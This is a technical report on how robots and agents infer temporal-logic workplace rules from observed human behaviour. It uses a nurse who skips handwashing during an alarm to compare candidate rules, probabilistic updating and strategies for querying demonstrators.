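# Asking demonstrators about observed rule violations

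## What does an observed rule violation leave undecided?

Robots and software agents can learn rules by watching people. For example, a hospital does not have to write down every custom of a ward for a delivery robot, because the robot can observe the nurses and look for rules that fit what they do. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) call this task norm inference in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*. The learner watches a person, called the demonstrator, and looks for a statement in a logical language that the demonstrator seems to be trying to satisfy, judging by how close the observed behaviour is to that of someone who is trying to satisfy it.

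People do not always keep their rules, so a learner that has settled on a rule will eventually see a demonstrator break it. There may never have been such a rule, and the earlier episodes fitted it by accident. The rule may have an exception that the learner had not met before. Or the rule may be exactly what the learner thought, and the demonstrator failed to follow it. The episode fits all three explanations, but each calls for a different revision.

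Most everyday rules are tied to a setting. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do, or not do, something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others follow it too. When they asked people which norms applied in scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms named belonged to only one scene. An observed violation may therefore be an exception, in a setting where the rule does not apply. It may equally be an ordinary lapse, since the definition requires only "enough" people to comply. Malle and colleagues conclude that observation alone will not make an agent competent with norms, and that it should also query people and ask for advice.

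### Rules about order and timing

Many workplace rules concern the order of events, so a learner cannot check them by looking at a single moment. Kasenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated care robot that should give care only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. They trained a standard method that learns rewards from behaviour and chooses actions from the current state alone. In each of 500 trials, it acted wrongly in 30% to 70% of time steps, because the current state usually did not include the patient's last signal. A designer could add that signal to the state by hand, but would first have to know that the rule depends on it.

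Temporal logic is a formal language for rules of this sort. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic in 1977 for infinite sequences of events. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi introduced the version for finite sequences, LTLf, in 2013. An LTLf formula is true or false of a trace, a finite record of an episode that lists which basic facts hold at each step. Any fact not listed at a step is false there. In the trace {wash}, {enter}, for example, somebody washes at the first step and somebody enters at the second. Formulas combine basic facts using the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, implies) and a few operators for time.

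| Operator | Reading |
|---|---|
| X A (next) | There is a next step, and A holds at it. |
| G A (always) | A holds now and at every later step of the trace. |
| F A (eventually) | A holds now or at some later step. |
| A U B (until) | B holds now or later, and A holds at every step before that. |
| A W B (weak until) | A holds at every step before B first holds, or to the end if B never does. |

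At the last step of a finite trace, "next" is always false because no next step exists, and weak until (A W B) reduces to "A or B" (Campbell and Greenberg, 2021, *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic*). *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) defines weak until as "either A U B, or always A".

The weak form suits a rule about washing. "(not enter) U wash" would require everyone to wash eventually, including a nurse who stays in the corridor for the whole episode. "(not enter) W wash" requires only that nobody enter before washing. It accepts the trace {wash}, {enter} and a trace in which nothing happens, but rejects {enter}, {wash}. It also accepts a single step {wash, enter}, where the nurse washes at the door as she goes in. The formula no longer restricts the trace after the first wash, so it makes sense only if each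 trace covers one visit to the room.

### A nurse enters without washing

Suppose a learner has watched a ward for some time and believes that nurses must wash before entering a sterile room. It then sees a nurse enter unwashed, carrying equipment, while an alarm sounds. A one-step trace, {alarm, carry, enter}, represents the whole episode. The learner now assigns a probability to each of four candidate rules, which are formulas that might state the true rule.

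| Candidate | Formula | Probability after the episode | Does the trace satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, so she slipped | (not enter) W wash | 0.4 | No |
| Alarm exception | (enter implies alarm) W wash | 0.3 | Yes |
| Carrying exception | (enter implies carry) W wash | 0.2 | Yes |
| No such rule | always true | 0.1 | Yes |

The verdicts follow from how weak until is read at the last step of a trace. This trace has only one step, so the strict rule reduces to "not enter, or wash". The nurse entered and did not wash, so the formula is false. The alarm exception reduces to "enter implies alarm, or wash". Both parts of the implication are true here, so the formula holds. The carrying exception holds for the same reason, with "carry" in place of "alarm". A learner with no rule accepts every trace.

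So the candidate rules apply to the same events but differ in which facts matter. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) makes this idea exact by looking for the smallest sets of facts that, for a given trace and formula, guarantee the verdict whatever else changes. Under the strict rule, the entry and the missing wash together guarantee a violation, and the alarm and the equipment play no part. Under the alarm exception, the alarm alone guarantees that the one-step trace complies.

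The alarm exception, as written, requires the alarm to be sounding at the step when the nurse enters, so it rejects {alarm}, {enter}, where the alarm stops just before she goes in. A hospital's real exception might allow that entry. It might also be narrower, and excuse an unwashed entry only when there is an alarm and the nurse has her hands full. The observed trace satisfies that narrower formula too, but the learner's list of candidate rules omits it. No answer can lead a learner to a rule it never considered, unless the answer also prompts it to widen the list. The example also assumes that the trace is accurate. If the nurse had washed round the corner, out of the learner's sight, she would not have broken the rule.

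The probabilities depend on how often the learner expects people to fail to follow a rule. Suppose the learner gave the strict rule a probability of 0.8 before the episode and divided the remaining 0.2 among the other three candidates in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. If it thinks an unwashed entry in these circumstances is six times as likely under a rule that permits it as under the strict rule, it arrives at the figures in the table. If it thinks nurses are very careful and sets the ratio at 24, the probability of the strict rule falls to about 0.14. If it thinks they are so careless that the rule makes no difference to what they do, the probability stays at 0.8 and the learner learns nothing about the rule from the episode.

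### Two unknowns: the rule and the person

The four candidates are possible rules. The learner also needs to know what the episode shows about the demonstrator. If the strict rule is correct, a slip is the obvious explanation, but not the only one.

*Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others*, a British study of behaviour during COVID-19, uses the psychologist James Reason's distinction between errors, in which an action fails to achieve its goal, and violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. Errors include slips and lapses, where the person fails to carry out a sound plan, and mistakes, where the plan itself is wrong. A learner that sees only the trace cannot tell whether a departure was deliberate, so this report calls any trace that breaks the rule a violation, whatever the person had in mind. A slip is then a violation that the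 demonstrator did not intend and would not defend.

Nurses' accounts show that the same visible omission can have several causes. In *Using a theory of planned behaviour framework to explore hand hygiene beliefs*, Australian hospital nurses discussed in focus groups why they sometimes fail to clean their hands. One described a slip, saying that she forgot without noticing and would not know unless somebody was watching and told her. Another remarked that "you don't think of yourself as having germs", which is closer to a false belief. A nurse who acts on a false belief does what she intends and would defend it, given what she thinks is true. Her mistake might concern the facts (she thinks this room is not sterile today) or the rule itself (nobody told her that it applies to people delivering equipment).

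A deliberate breach can be a habit. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* reports 31 breaches of procedure described by pharmacists and their support staff. Fourteen, the largest group, were routine violations, meaning shortcuts that staff took regularly, such as dispensing medicine from unsigned prescriptions issued by a local practice. Eight were situational, meaning that the organisation had made full compliance hard, for example through a heavy workload, and staff saw the breach as the way to get the job done. Four were meant to make the work run better, and five were exceptional. The sample is small and rests on what staff chose to disclose, so the proportions may not hold in other workplaces.

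Finally, the nurse may have broken the washing rule because a stronger rule took priority. Malle and colleagues note that communities demand some norms more strongly than others, and that when every action breaks some norm, the sensible choice is to break the weaker one. An alarm could create that conflict. One of the Australian nurses said that nobody walks to the sink first when a patient falls. In *Hand hygiene knowledge, attitude, barriers and improvement measures among healthcare workers*, a survey in South Korea, nurses rated "hand hygiene is difficult in an emergency" highest of fourteen barriers to compliance.

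Given those results, the learner could realistically wonder about an alarm, but they do not favour the alarm exception over the strict rule, because a barrier is a reason people fail to do what they still think they should. The same emergency could be an excuse that the rule recognises, a distraction that causes slips, or a situation in which duties conflict.

Exceptions and priorities are especially hard to tell apart because in this episode the nurse would enter unwashed under either one. They would differ if another nurse were already attending to the alarm. If the rule has an exception for alarms, a second nurse may still enter unwashed, because the exception depends only on the alarm. If the duty to respond merely outweighs the duty to wash, she should wash, because she has no duty to respond.

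Knowing why the nurse didn't wash also doesn't settle what the rule is. Suppose the true rule includes the alarm exception. The nurse complied with it, but she may have simply forgotten to wash at a time when the alarm happened to excuse her. A learner that discovered she forgot still couldn't rule out the exception.

A finer measure of the violation does not separate the causes either. Kasenberg and colleagues score how badly a sequence of events breaks a formula by the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted for the rest to satisfy it, with later steps counting for less. A nurse who forgot and a nurse who could not be bothered get the same score. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result about rewards. The same behaviour fits more than one combination of what an agent wants and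 how it plans, and a preference for simple explanations does not resolve the ambiguity, so the learner needs some further assumption about the agent.

### Why the cause of a violation affects trust

The learner may have inferred other rules from watching this nurse, about gloves, gowns or medicines. How far it should still rely on them depends on why she went in without washing her hands.

If the violation was a slip, the demonstrator's usual practice is still a good guide to the rules, but the learner should allow for an occasional stray episode because the demonstrator sometimes fails to do what she means to. If she broke the rule to follow a stronger one, the learner has even less reason for doubt, because she knew both rules and ranked them.

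A false belief about the rule is worse, since it will skew all of her demonstrations on that subject in the same direction. A nurse who thinks the rule exempts anyone carrying equipment will enter unwashed every time she carries something, and a learner that watches her for longer will only become surer of an exception that does not exist. A false belief about this one room does much less harm. If the breach was deliberate, it matters whether it was a habit. A nurse who routinely takes shortcuts will regularly give misleading examples, especially for rules that are tiresome to follow, though her conduct may still be reliable under rules that take her no effort.

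Research on learning rewards gives some support for this. *Human irrationality (2021)* compares ways people depart from rational choice, and finds that a learner that wrongly assumes a rational demonstrator can end up worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. But a learner with the right model of how the person errs can use the errors to learn about what the person wants. The paper studies rewards, not temporal rules, but I see no reason why wrongly assuming rationality would be less dangerous with rules.

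### What the learner keeps track of, and what it can ask

A learner can keep track of the open possibilities in two ways. The first is a version space, the set of candidate rules consistent with every answer so far. Before the learner has asked anything, it contains all four candidates, including the strict rule. Seeing the nurse enter eliminates none of them, because nobody has told the learner whether her entry was acceptable. If a reliable judge called it acceptable, the learner would eliminate the strict rule, and if the judge called it unacceptable, the learner would eliminate the other three.

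Version spaces can be very large. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) worked with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. Their learner is guaranteed to end with the right rule only if that rule is among the formulas it searches, and the nurse example has the same limit.

The second way is a belief, which assigns a probability to each candidate, as in the column of figures above. Unlike a version space, a belief can show that the alarm exception is more likely than the carrying exception. If the learner became certain that the nurse's entry was acceptable, the probability of the strict rule would fall to zero and the others would rise in proportion, to 0.5 for the alarm exception, about 0.33 for the carrying exception and about 0.17 for no rule. A learner with a belief can also use an answer it only partly trusts, by shifting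 the probabilities without removing any candidate, whereas a version space does not recover a rule discarded because of one wrong answer.

There are four kinds of question that the learner might put to the nurse:

- A membership question asks whether one given trace is acceptable, for instance whether it was all right to go in as she did.
- A question about an altered episode changes one or more circumstances or actions and asks for a verdict on the result: would it have been all right without the alarm?
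- A reason question asks why she broke the rule.
- A request for a correction asks her to supply a changed version of the episode that shows what should have happened.

Asking the demonstrator for a verdict mainly helps the learner identify the rule, whereas asking for a reason may also reveal whether she forgot, misunderstood or acted deliberately. The questions also differ in how much effort they take and in information gain, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty.

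### Systems that do part of the work

No published system seems to combine inferring temporal rules from people's behaviour, detecting that a demonstrator has broken one, and asking that demonstrator about it.

The closest example is the robot trainer in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), which maintains a probability distribution over temporal-logic formulas. In a user study, each participant gave a robot two demonstrations of setting a dinner table. The robot then performed the task three times, each time in a way whose acceptability was uncertain, and the participant said whether the result was acceptable. For all 27 participants whose data the study includes, the trained robot made no errors in the final test.

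But Shah and colleagues assume that every demonstration is acceptable, and the robot asks only about its own performances. When a demonstration breaks a candidate formula, their learner gives the formula a likelihood so low that it is nearly ruled out. If the learner were shown the nurse's unwashed entry as a demonstration, it would all but abandon the strict rule, even if the rule was correct and she had merely slipped.

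Roy and Huang's learner starts from labelled traces. It asks for verdicts on traces and can also ask, in ordinary language, whether something required is missing or out of order. In the experiments, a program that already has the target rule answers these questions. There are no human demonstrators, so the learner never observes a person breaking a rule.

Other systems ask people about norms without starting from something a person did wrong. In *What am I allowed to do here? (2020)*, the humanoid robot Pepper asks a human partner which actions are permissible in a place such as a library. It picks its questions at random and asks at most three per location, a limit the researchers set to avoid annoying people. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, come closer to the nurse's case because their robot reasons about an apparent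 violation. The robot has a rule against throwing away other people's belongings. When it starts to discard an object and is told not to, it infers that the object probably has an owner. But the violation is the robot's own, and the robot revises its belief about ownership without changing the rule. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors (2019)*, a person asks an artificial agent which of its temporal-logic rules it broke, and the agent answers.

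Research on inferring norms from behaviour covers the first part of the sequence but not the asking. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, search for formulas that fit what an agent does. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, model a learner that updates its beliefs about norms as it watches experienced agents. In *NormGym*, a test bed by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a newcomer to a simulated community has to work out a hidden norm, and a red cross marks anyone who breaks it. The newcomer can move or wait but cannot ask. Even with violations marked, as the nurse's entry is not, the language models tested learned less from other agents' violations than from their own.

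Most of the evidence on questioning a violator therefore comes from studies that each examine only part of the process, and in several of them an experimenter or a program answers the questions.

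## Can more watching settle the matter without a question?

A learner that cannot question the nurse must infer the rules from behaviour alone. The simplest approach is to assume that everyone it watches is obeying them. Scheutz and Little describe such a learner in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. When it sees an action in a given state, it records that action as obligatory there. If it later sees somebody act differently in the same state, it records both actions as permitted. It treats anything it has not seen as forbidden. Suppose this learner watches a nurse reach the door with an alarm sounding and her hands full, a situation it has not seen before, and she goes in without washing. It would conclude that nurses in that situation must go in without washing. If another nurse then stopped to wash, it would conclude that both actions were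 permitted, because it cannot conclude that anyone broke a rule.

Other learners tolerate some violations. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) modifies a method that permanently discards an obligation after a single violation. The modified learner keeps an obligation if the ratio of compliances to violations is high enough. If nurses washed on 19 visits and failed to on one, the ratio is 19, so the learner keeps the washing rule at a threshold of 10 and drops it at a threshold of 30. The designer sets the threshold, and so decides in advance how many violations the learner will attribute to error.

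*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for errors in the record. Its learner looks for the shortest formula that separates good traces from bad ones, and it may misclassify a fixed share of them. It may also change a few facts in each trace before checking it. If it may change one fact, it can add "wash" to {alarm, carry, enter}, and the nurse's entry then satisfies the strict rule. That change is correct if a sensor missed the wash, but not if the nurse forgot to wash. The method also relies on traces labelled as bad, because very weak formulas fit a set of good ones, and on a ward nobody labels what the nurses do.

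### Rules that are hard to satisfy by accident

The norm inference method in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* works without labels by comparing the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random. It searches for formulas that use few symbols and explain the demonstrator's behaviour well. To score the explanation, it takes the demonstrator's violation cost, which is the number of time steps that must be deleted for the rest to comply, and subtracts the cost expected from random behaviour. A lower score means a better explanation.

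Kasenberg and colleagues explain that a good norm is one that the demonstrator more or less satisfies and that is hard to satisfy without trying. "Always true" fails this test because a random agent satisfies it too. Counting steps also makes the method tolerant of occasional lapses, since one lapse adds only one step to the total. A yes-or-no score would not distinguish a nurse who once forgot to wash from a nurse who never washed.

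To see how this affects the four candidates, suppose the learner watches 20 visits to the sterile room, and an alarm sounds during one. The nurse carries equipment on four visits, including the one with the alarm, and washes on every visit except that one. A random agent would go in unwashed on half of the visits. The figures below leave out the discount for later steps and count "weak until" as one symbol.

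| Candidate | Symbols | Nurse's cost | Random agent's cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict rule | 4 | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| Alarm exception | 5 | 0 | 9.5 | −9.5 |
| Carrying exception | 5 | 0 | 8 | −8 |

The method keeps every formula that no other formula beats on both objectives. The carrying exception drops out because the strict rule is shorter and has a better score. The other three stay. The alarm exception fits slightly better than the strict rule but is slightly longer, and the method leaves designers to decide how much better the fit must be to justify an extra symbol. So the method allows for the violation but doesn't determine whether it was a slip or an exception.

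In one test of the method, the demonstrator kept trying to reach a good state, but each attempt had only a 1% chance of success. The learner found the intended rule in only 2 of 20 runs when it scored the resulting states, but in all 20 when it scored the demonstrator's actions. An action-based score could therefore allow for a nurse who presses an empty soap dispenser and then goes in, but not for one who forgets, because a nurse who forgets does not try. In the other test, with a simulated cleaning robot, the learner never recovered the robot's formula, but found shorter ones that led to the same behaviour, such as "the room is always clean". With action-based scoring, this took about nine hours on average in a world of only 77 states.

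A good score does not prove that the demonstrator has a rule. Kasenberg and colleagues ran 50 trials with a simulated demonstrator that had no norms and collected random rewards on a small grid. Norm inference still returned norms, and an agent that followed them often earned almost as much as the demonstrator. Such norms are useful for predicting behaviour, but they don't show that the demonstrator would have been wrong to act differently.

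### Rules that give way to other rules

The nurse may have known the washing rule but given something else priority. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, represent such priorities by giving each norm a weight as well as a temporal formula. At every time step, an agent can keep a norm or suspend it. Suspending a norm adds a penalty equal to its weight, with later steps counting slightly less, and the agent looks for the course of action with the lowest expected total penalty.

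In one scenario, a robot vacuum cleaner finds broken glass on the floor. It has duties to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (weight 200), and keep people from injury (weight 40,000). The robot cannot warn anyone, and at each step there is a one-in-eight chance that a person changes rooms and walks into the glass. Leaving the glass there for even one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, but the penalty is only 200, so the robot vacuums it up.

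Here the designers supply both the norms and the weights. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) outlines a method for inferring the weights from behaviour. Given a list of norms and some observed behaviour, it finds the weights under which the best course of action comes closest to what the demonstrator did. If the list included a duty to answer alarms, the method could account for the unwashed entry by giving that duty a larger weight than washing, but an alarm exception would account for it equally well. Planning time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, and Scheutz and Little write that these methods were feasible only in small domains.

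A learner can also let new behaviour override a rule it has already learned. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) describes a system, SYMPLEX, that learns to drive in a traffic simulation by alternating between two steps. First, it learns by trial and error how to reach its goal, and picks out an action that it rates best but the expert drivers never take. Then a rule-learning program generalises from such actions to a readable rule, such as "stay on the road", and the system penalises breaking it, with larger penalties for newer rules.

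Once SYMPLEX had learned to stay on the road, Deane and Ray gave it new expert trajectories from a larger map with a pothole. From these it learned a rule against driving into the pothole. The car then left the road despite the penalty, went round the pothole and carried on to its goal. An absolute rule against leaving the road would have left it stuck. The system acted as though the road rule had an exception, although the rule had not changed.

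SYMPLEX assumes its experts are right, so it could not distinguish an expert who drifted off the road by mistake from one who swerved to avoid something. A person could help to tell them apart. Deane and Ray describe how a user might reject "stay on the road" when the system proposes it, steer the system towards rules that mention potholes, or supply an informative example. They illustrate these features but do not measure how much difference they make.

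### When repetition is enough

One unwashed entry is weak evidence, but several can be strong evidence. Suppose nurses forget to wash on 5% of entries regardless of circumstances, and that if there is an alarm exception, they use it half the time. An unwashed entry during an alarm then has a probability of 0.05 under the strict rule and 0.5 under the exception, so it favours the exception by 10 to 1. A washed entry during an alarm has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.5, so it favours the strict rule by 1.9 to 1.

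After the original episode, the learner gave the alarm exception a probability of 0.3 and the strict rule 0.4, which is odds of 3 to 4. Another unwashed entry during an alarm would change the odds to 7.5 to 1 in favour of the exception, and one more would make them 75 to 1. Progress would be slower in practice because nurses who have an exception still wash half the time. The learner needs roughly six more alarm entries to reach odds of 99 to 1 for the exception if it is real, and roughly nine to reach the same odds for the strict rule if that is right.

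Entries without an alarm do not help tell the two rules apart, because both require washing then, but they do help show that there is some rule. If nurses without a rule would wash half the time, ten washed entries in a row favour a rule by about 600 to 1. So when a circumstance comes up often and slips are rare, a patient learner may not need to ask a question.

### When repetition does not help

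Alarms may be too rare. If one coincides with every 200th entry and the learner sees 20 entries a day, it will see an alarm entry once every ten days, and seeing six will take two months. Until then, it has to act on a rule it is unsure of.

The calculation also assumed that alarms do not make nurses forgetful. That is doubtful, because the South Korean nurses rated emergencies as the biggest barrier to hand hygiene. If nurses forget to wash on 40% of entries during alarms, an unwashed entry favours the exception by only 1.25 to 1. The learner would then need about 240 alarm entries instead of six. At one every ten days, that would take more than six years. If nurses forget on 50%, the strict rule and the exception predict the same behaviour, so the learner cannot tell them apart by watching.

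Two circumstances may also always occur together. Suppose nurses bring equipment into the room whenever an alarm sounds and at no other time. The alarm exception and the carrying exception then permit the same entries. Repeated unwashed entries would nearly rule out the strict rule, but the odds between the two exceptions would stay at 3 to 2 however long the learner watched.

A habit is worse, because it misleads the learner. If this nurse skips washing during every alarm because washing is a nuisance, then after three more alarms the learner will put the odds at 750 to 1 in favour of an exception that does not exist. Watching her colleagues would help if the habit were hers alone, but staff can share a shortcut, as the pharmacy staff did with unsigned prescriptions. If the whole ward takes the shortcut, an observer cannot tell it from a permitted exception by watching.

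Signs of disapproval might reveal that a violation is a habit rather than an accepted exception to the rule. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* points out that sanctions are evidence that a norm exists, so a colleague's rebuke would be evidence against an exception. But Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues note that it is difficult to learn from sanctions where people largely comply, because few sanctions occur. And if everyone takes the same shortcut, nobody is likely to object to it.

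### Separating rules from errors

The trouble with habits is an instance of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved for rewards. They model a person as a reward function (what she wants) and a planner (how she acts on it). Even knowing what she would do in every situation does not rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly those actions.

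Their example is a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and judge from his confident play that he will win.

Preferring simple explanations does not let the learner rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a pair, made up of what a person wants and how she acts on it, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. They find that some absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, her only wish is to do whatever she in fact does. Every sensible pair also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which she wants the reverse but pursues it so badly that she behaves the same way.

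They also argue that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it must include a lot of detail about human biases. They present this as a conjecture, and I find it the weakest step, because human behaviour is complicated enough that a complex pair might still be the shortest way to generate it. But the result about opposites does not depend on this step.

The same argument applies to rules if we replace the reward with a rule and the planner with a pattern of errors. "Nurses must wash, but they always forget during alarms" predicts the same traces as "nurses need not wash during alarms, and they never do". Even "nurses must not wash before entering, but they nearly always do" fits most of the traces. The list of four candidates excludes that last rule only because a designer chose the list.

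A designer could justify leaving it out by assuming that people follow their rules more often than not. This rules out the absurd explanations, but it does not settle the nurse's case, because if alarms are rare, nurses who forget to wash during every one of them still follow the strict rule nearly all the time.

An assumption that connects errors in one setting with errors in another would help. For example, the learner might assume that a nurse who is distracted by an alarm will neglect other duties too. It could then look at a rule that has no plausible exception for alarms, such as locking the medicine cupboard. If nurses lock the cupboard as reliably during alarms as at other times, distraction becomes a poor explanation for why the nurse entered without washing.

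Knowing when people slip would help as well. If nurses slip on 2% of entries early in a shift and 20% at the end, an unwashed entry during an early alarm favours the exception by 25 to 1, and one during a late alarm by only 2.5 to 1. *Human irrationality* gives an example, involving rewards, in which the error itself is informative. A rational person avoids a hole whichever of two nearby rewards is larger, so her path does not show which she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

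Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind. Learning the pattern of errors entirely from data has proved harder. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that a learned planner can do better than a wrong assumption about the demonstrator, but that the approximations needed to learn it reduce performance by much more than this improvement. It recommends combining flexible learning with what is already known about human biases.

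The argument still partly applies to asking, because an answer is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply accepting people's judgements of their own rationality, which can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. A learner that asks the nurse whether her entry was acceptable has to assume that she usually answers such questions correctly. But it no longer has to know how often nurses forget to wash in an emergency, or wait for the next alarm.

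## How does a learner choose a case for the demonstrator to judge?

The learner's simplest question about the nurse's unwashed entry is whether it was acceptable. This is a membership question, and the yes-or-no answer is the trace's label. If she says her entry was acceptable, the strict rule is wrong, but three other candidates remain, so the learner has to choose another case for her to judge. Her verdict on some cases would teach the learner nothing. For example, all four candidates accept a visit in which she washes and then enters.

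### Asking about a case or asking about a rule

Much of the theory of learning by asking comes from the computer scientist Dana Angluin. Her paper *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) describes several kinds of question that a learner could ask a teacher who knows the right answer. In her example, the learner wants to know which poker hands beat which. In a membership question, the learner names two hands and asks whether the first beats the second. In an equivalence question, the learner proposes a whole rule, such as "the first hand wins if it has two or three cards of equal value", and asks whether it is exactly right. If it is wrong, the teacher must also give a counterexample, such as a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, which the proposed rule wrongly counts as a win.

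On the ward, an example of an equivalence question is "Is the rule that nobody may enter before washing unless an alarm is sounding?" A nurse who answers no must also describe a visit that the rule gets wrong.

Counterexamples can save a learner many attempts. Suppose a door opens for only one sequence of 20 key presses, each either 0 or 1. A learner that can only try sequences may need more than a million attempts, because each failure rules out just one sequence. If the learner can instead propose the rule "no sequence opens the door", the teacher has to refute it by giving the sequence that does.

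Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner with both kinds of question can efficiently identify any rule that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton reads a trace one step at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, so the result covers the rules in this report. The strict washing rule needs three states: nobody has washed or entered yet, somebody washed in time, or somebody entered unwashed.

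It is hard to find a person who can answer equivalence questions. Angluin thought it reasonable to ask an expert to classify cases, but warned that it may be unreasonable to expect correct answers about whole rules. Two experiments support her warning. Both asked people whether a specification guaranteed that a team would win a simple game on a grid. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTLf that also handles numerical quantities and time limits.

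In the earlier experiment, *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people, who chose the right one of three answers 45% of the time. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Participants also tended to approve specifications. They were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. That bias would be especially harmful to a learner that stops asking as soon as somebody approves its rule.

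Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to help people by making them work through examples. Their 55 participants chose between only two answers and averaged 65%. Two groups had to construct trajectories to support each answer, in effect searching for a counterexample. They scored 66% and 67%, against 62% for people who simply answered. The difference was not significant, but the groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

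These specifications were much longer than the washing rule, with 17 to 49 symbols in the earlier study and 43 to 97 in the later one, so a nurse might judge one short sentence more accurately. But the participants had to answer only half of an equivalence question. They had to check that everything the specification allowed was a win, but not that it allowed every way of winning.

In some settings, a learner can answer its own questions without asking a person. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that learns which sequences of events earn rewards in a simulated world. The agent answers membership questions by carrying out a sequence and observing the reward, and it tests a proposed rule by acting on it. Washing earns no such reward in a hospital ward, so the learner there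 depends on people for its labels.

### Finding a case on which two rules disagree

Roy and Huang replace the equivalence question with a series of membership questions. As Roy and Huang point out, some earlier learners for temporal logic needed a teacher who could assess whole formulas. Another asked users to judge behaviours instead, but chose them using a small set of candidates that might not include the right rule. Their own learner works as follows:

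1. It collects labels for a few initial traces.
2. It lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with those labels, and adopts one of the smallest as its hypothesis.
3. It picks another formula from the list, called a rival, and looks for a distinguishing trace, which one of the two formulas accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, the formulas mean the same thing, and it drops the rival without asking anything.
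4. If it finds a distinguishing trace, it asks the teacher to label it and deletes every formula that disagrees with the label. If this deletes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place.
5. It repeats the comparison until no remaining formula differs from the hypothesis.

The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language, but the method does not need them.

The learner first looks for a distinguishing trace in a pool of short traces. If it finds none, it uses formula progression, which means reading a trace one step at a time and working out what each formula still requires of the rest. If B holds at a step, a rule of the form A W B requires nothing more of the trace. If only A holds, the same rule applies to the rest of the trace. If neither holds, the trace has broken the rule, and no later step can change that.

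For example, the alarm exception permits unwashed entry only if the alarm is sounding when someone enters. A wider exception might permit unwashed entry at any time after an alarm has started. The learner can write this as "(not enter) W (wash or alarm)", which means that nobody enters before a wash or an alarm. No one-step trace distinguishes the two formulas, so the search tries two-step traces and finds {alarm}, {enter}.

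| Step read | What the alarm exception still requires | What the wider exception still requires |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | (enter implies alarm) W wash | (not enter) W (wash or alarm) |
| {alarm} | The same formula as before | Nothing |
| {enter} | The trace has broken the rule | Nothing |

After the first step, the trace satisfies both formulas, but they now require different things. The second step violates the formula with the alarm exception but still satisfies the one with the wider exception. The learner can therefore ask whether a nurse may enter without washing just after an alarm has stopped.

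The search tries shorter traces before longer ones, so any distinguishing trace it finds is as short as possible. It abandons any line of search in which both formulas require the same thing, because no continuation could separate them. If no lines of search remain and no distinguishing trace has been found, this proves that the formulas are equivalent.

### How many labels the learner needs

Each label eliminates either the hypothesis or the rival, along with every formula equivalent to the one eliminated. The true rule always agrees with the labels, so it stays on the list. If the list contains N rules that differ in meaning, the learner therefore needs at most N − 1 labels after the initial ones, which is at most three for the four candidates on the ward.

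Angluin describes sets of N rules for which any learner needs N − 1 questions in the worst case, so no method can do better in general. The door that opens for only one sequence is an example. But most labels eliminate many rules at once. If each label eliminated half of the remaining rules, a learner could find the right rule among a million with only about 20 labels.

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target rules. For 20 of them, the learner could ask about any sequence of events. The other 16 belonged to simulated environments, such as an office where a robot fetches coffee and a grid where a taxi collects a passenger, and the learner could ask only about sequences that could happen there. The learner started each run with ten randomly generated sequences. When it compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found a rule equivalent to the target in all 180 runs, whichever order it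 compared them in.

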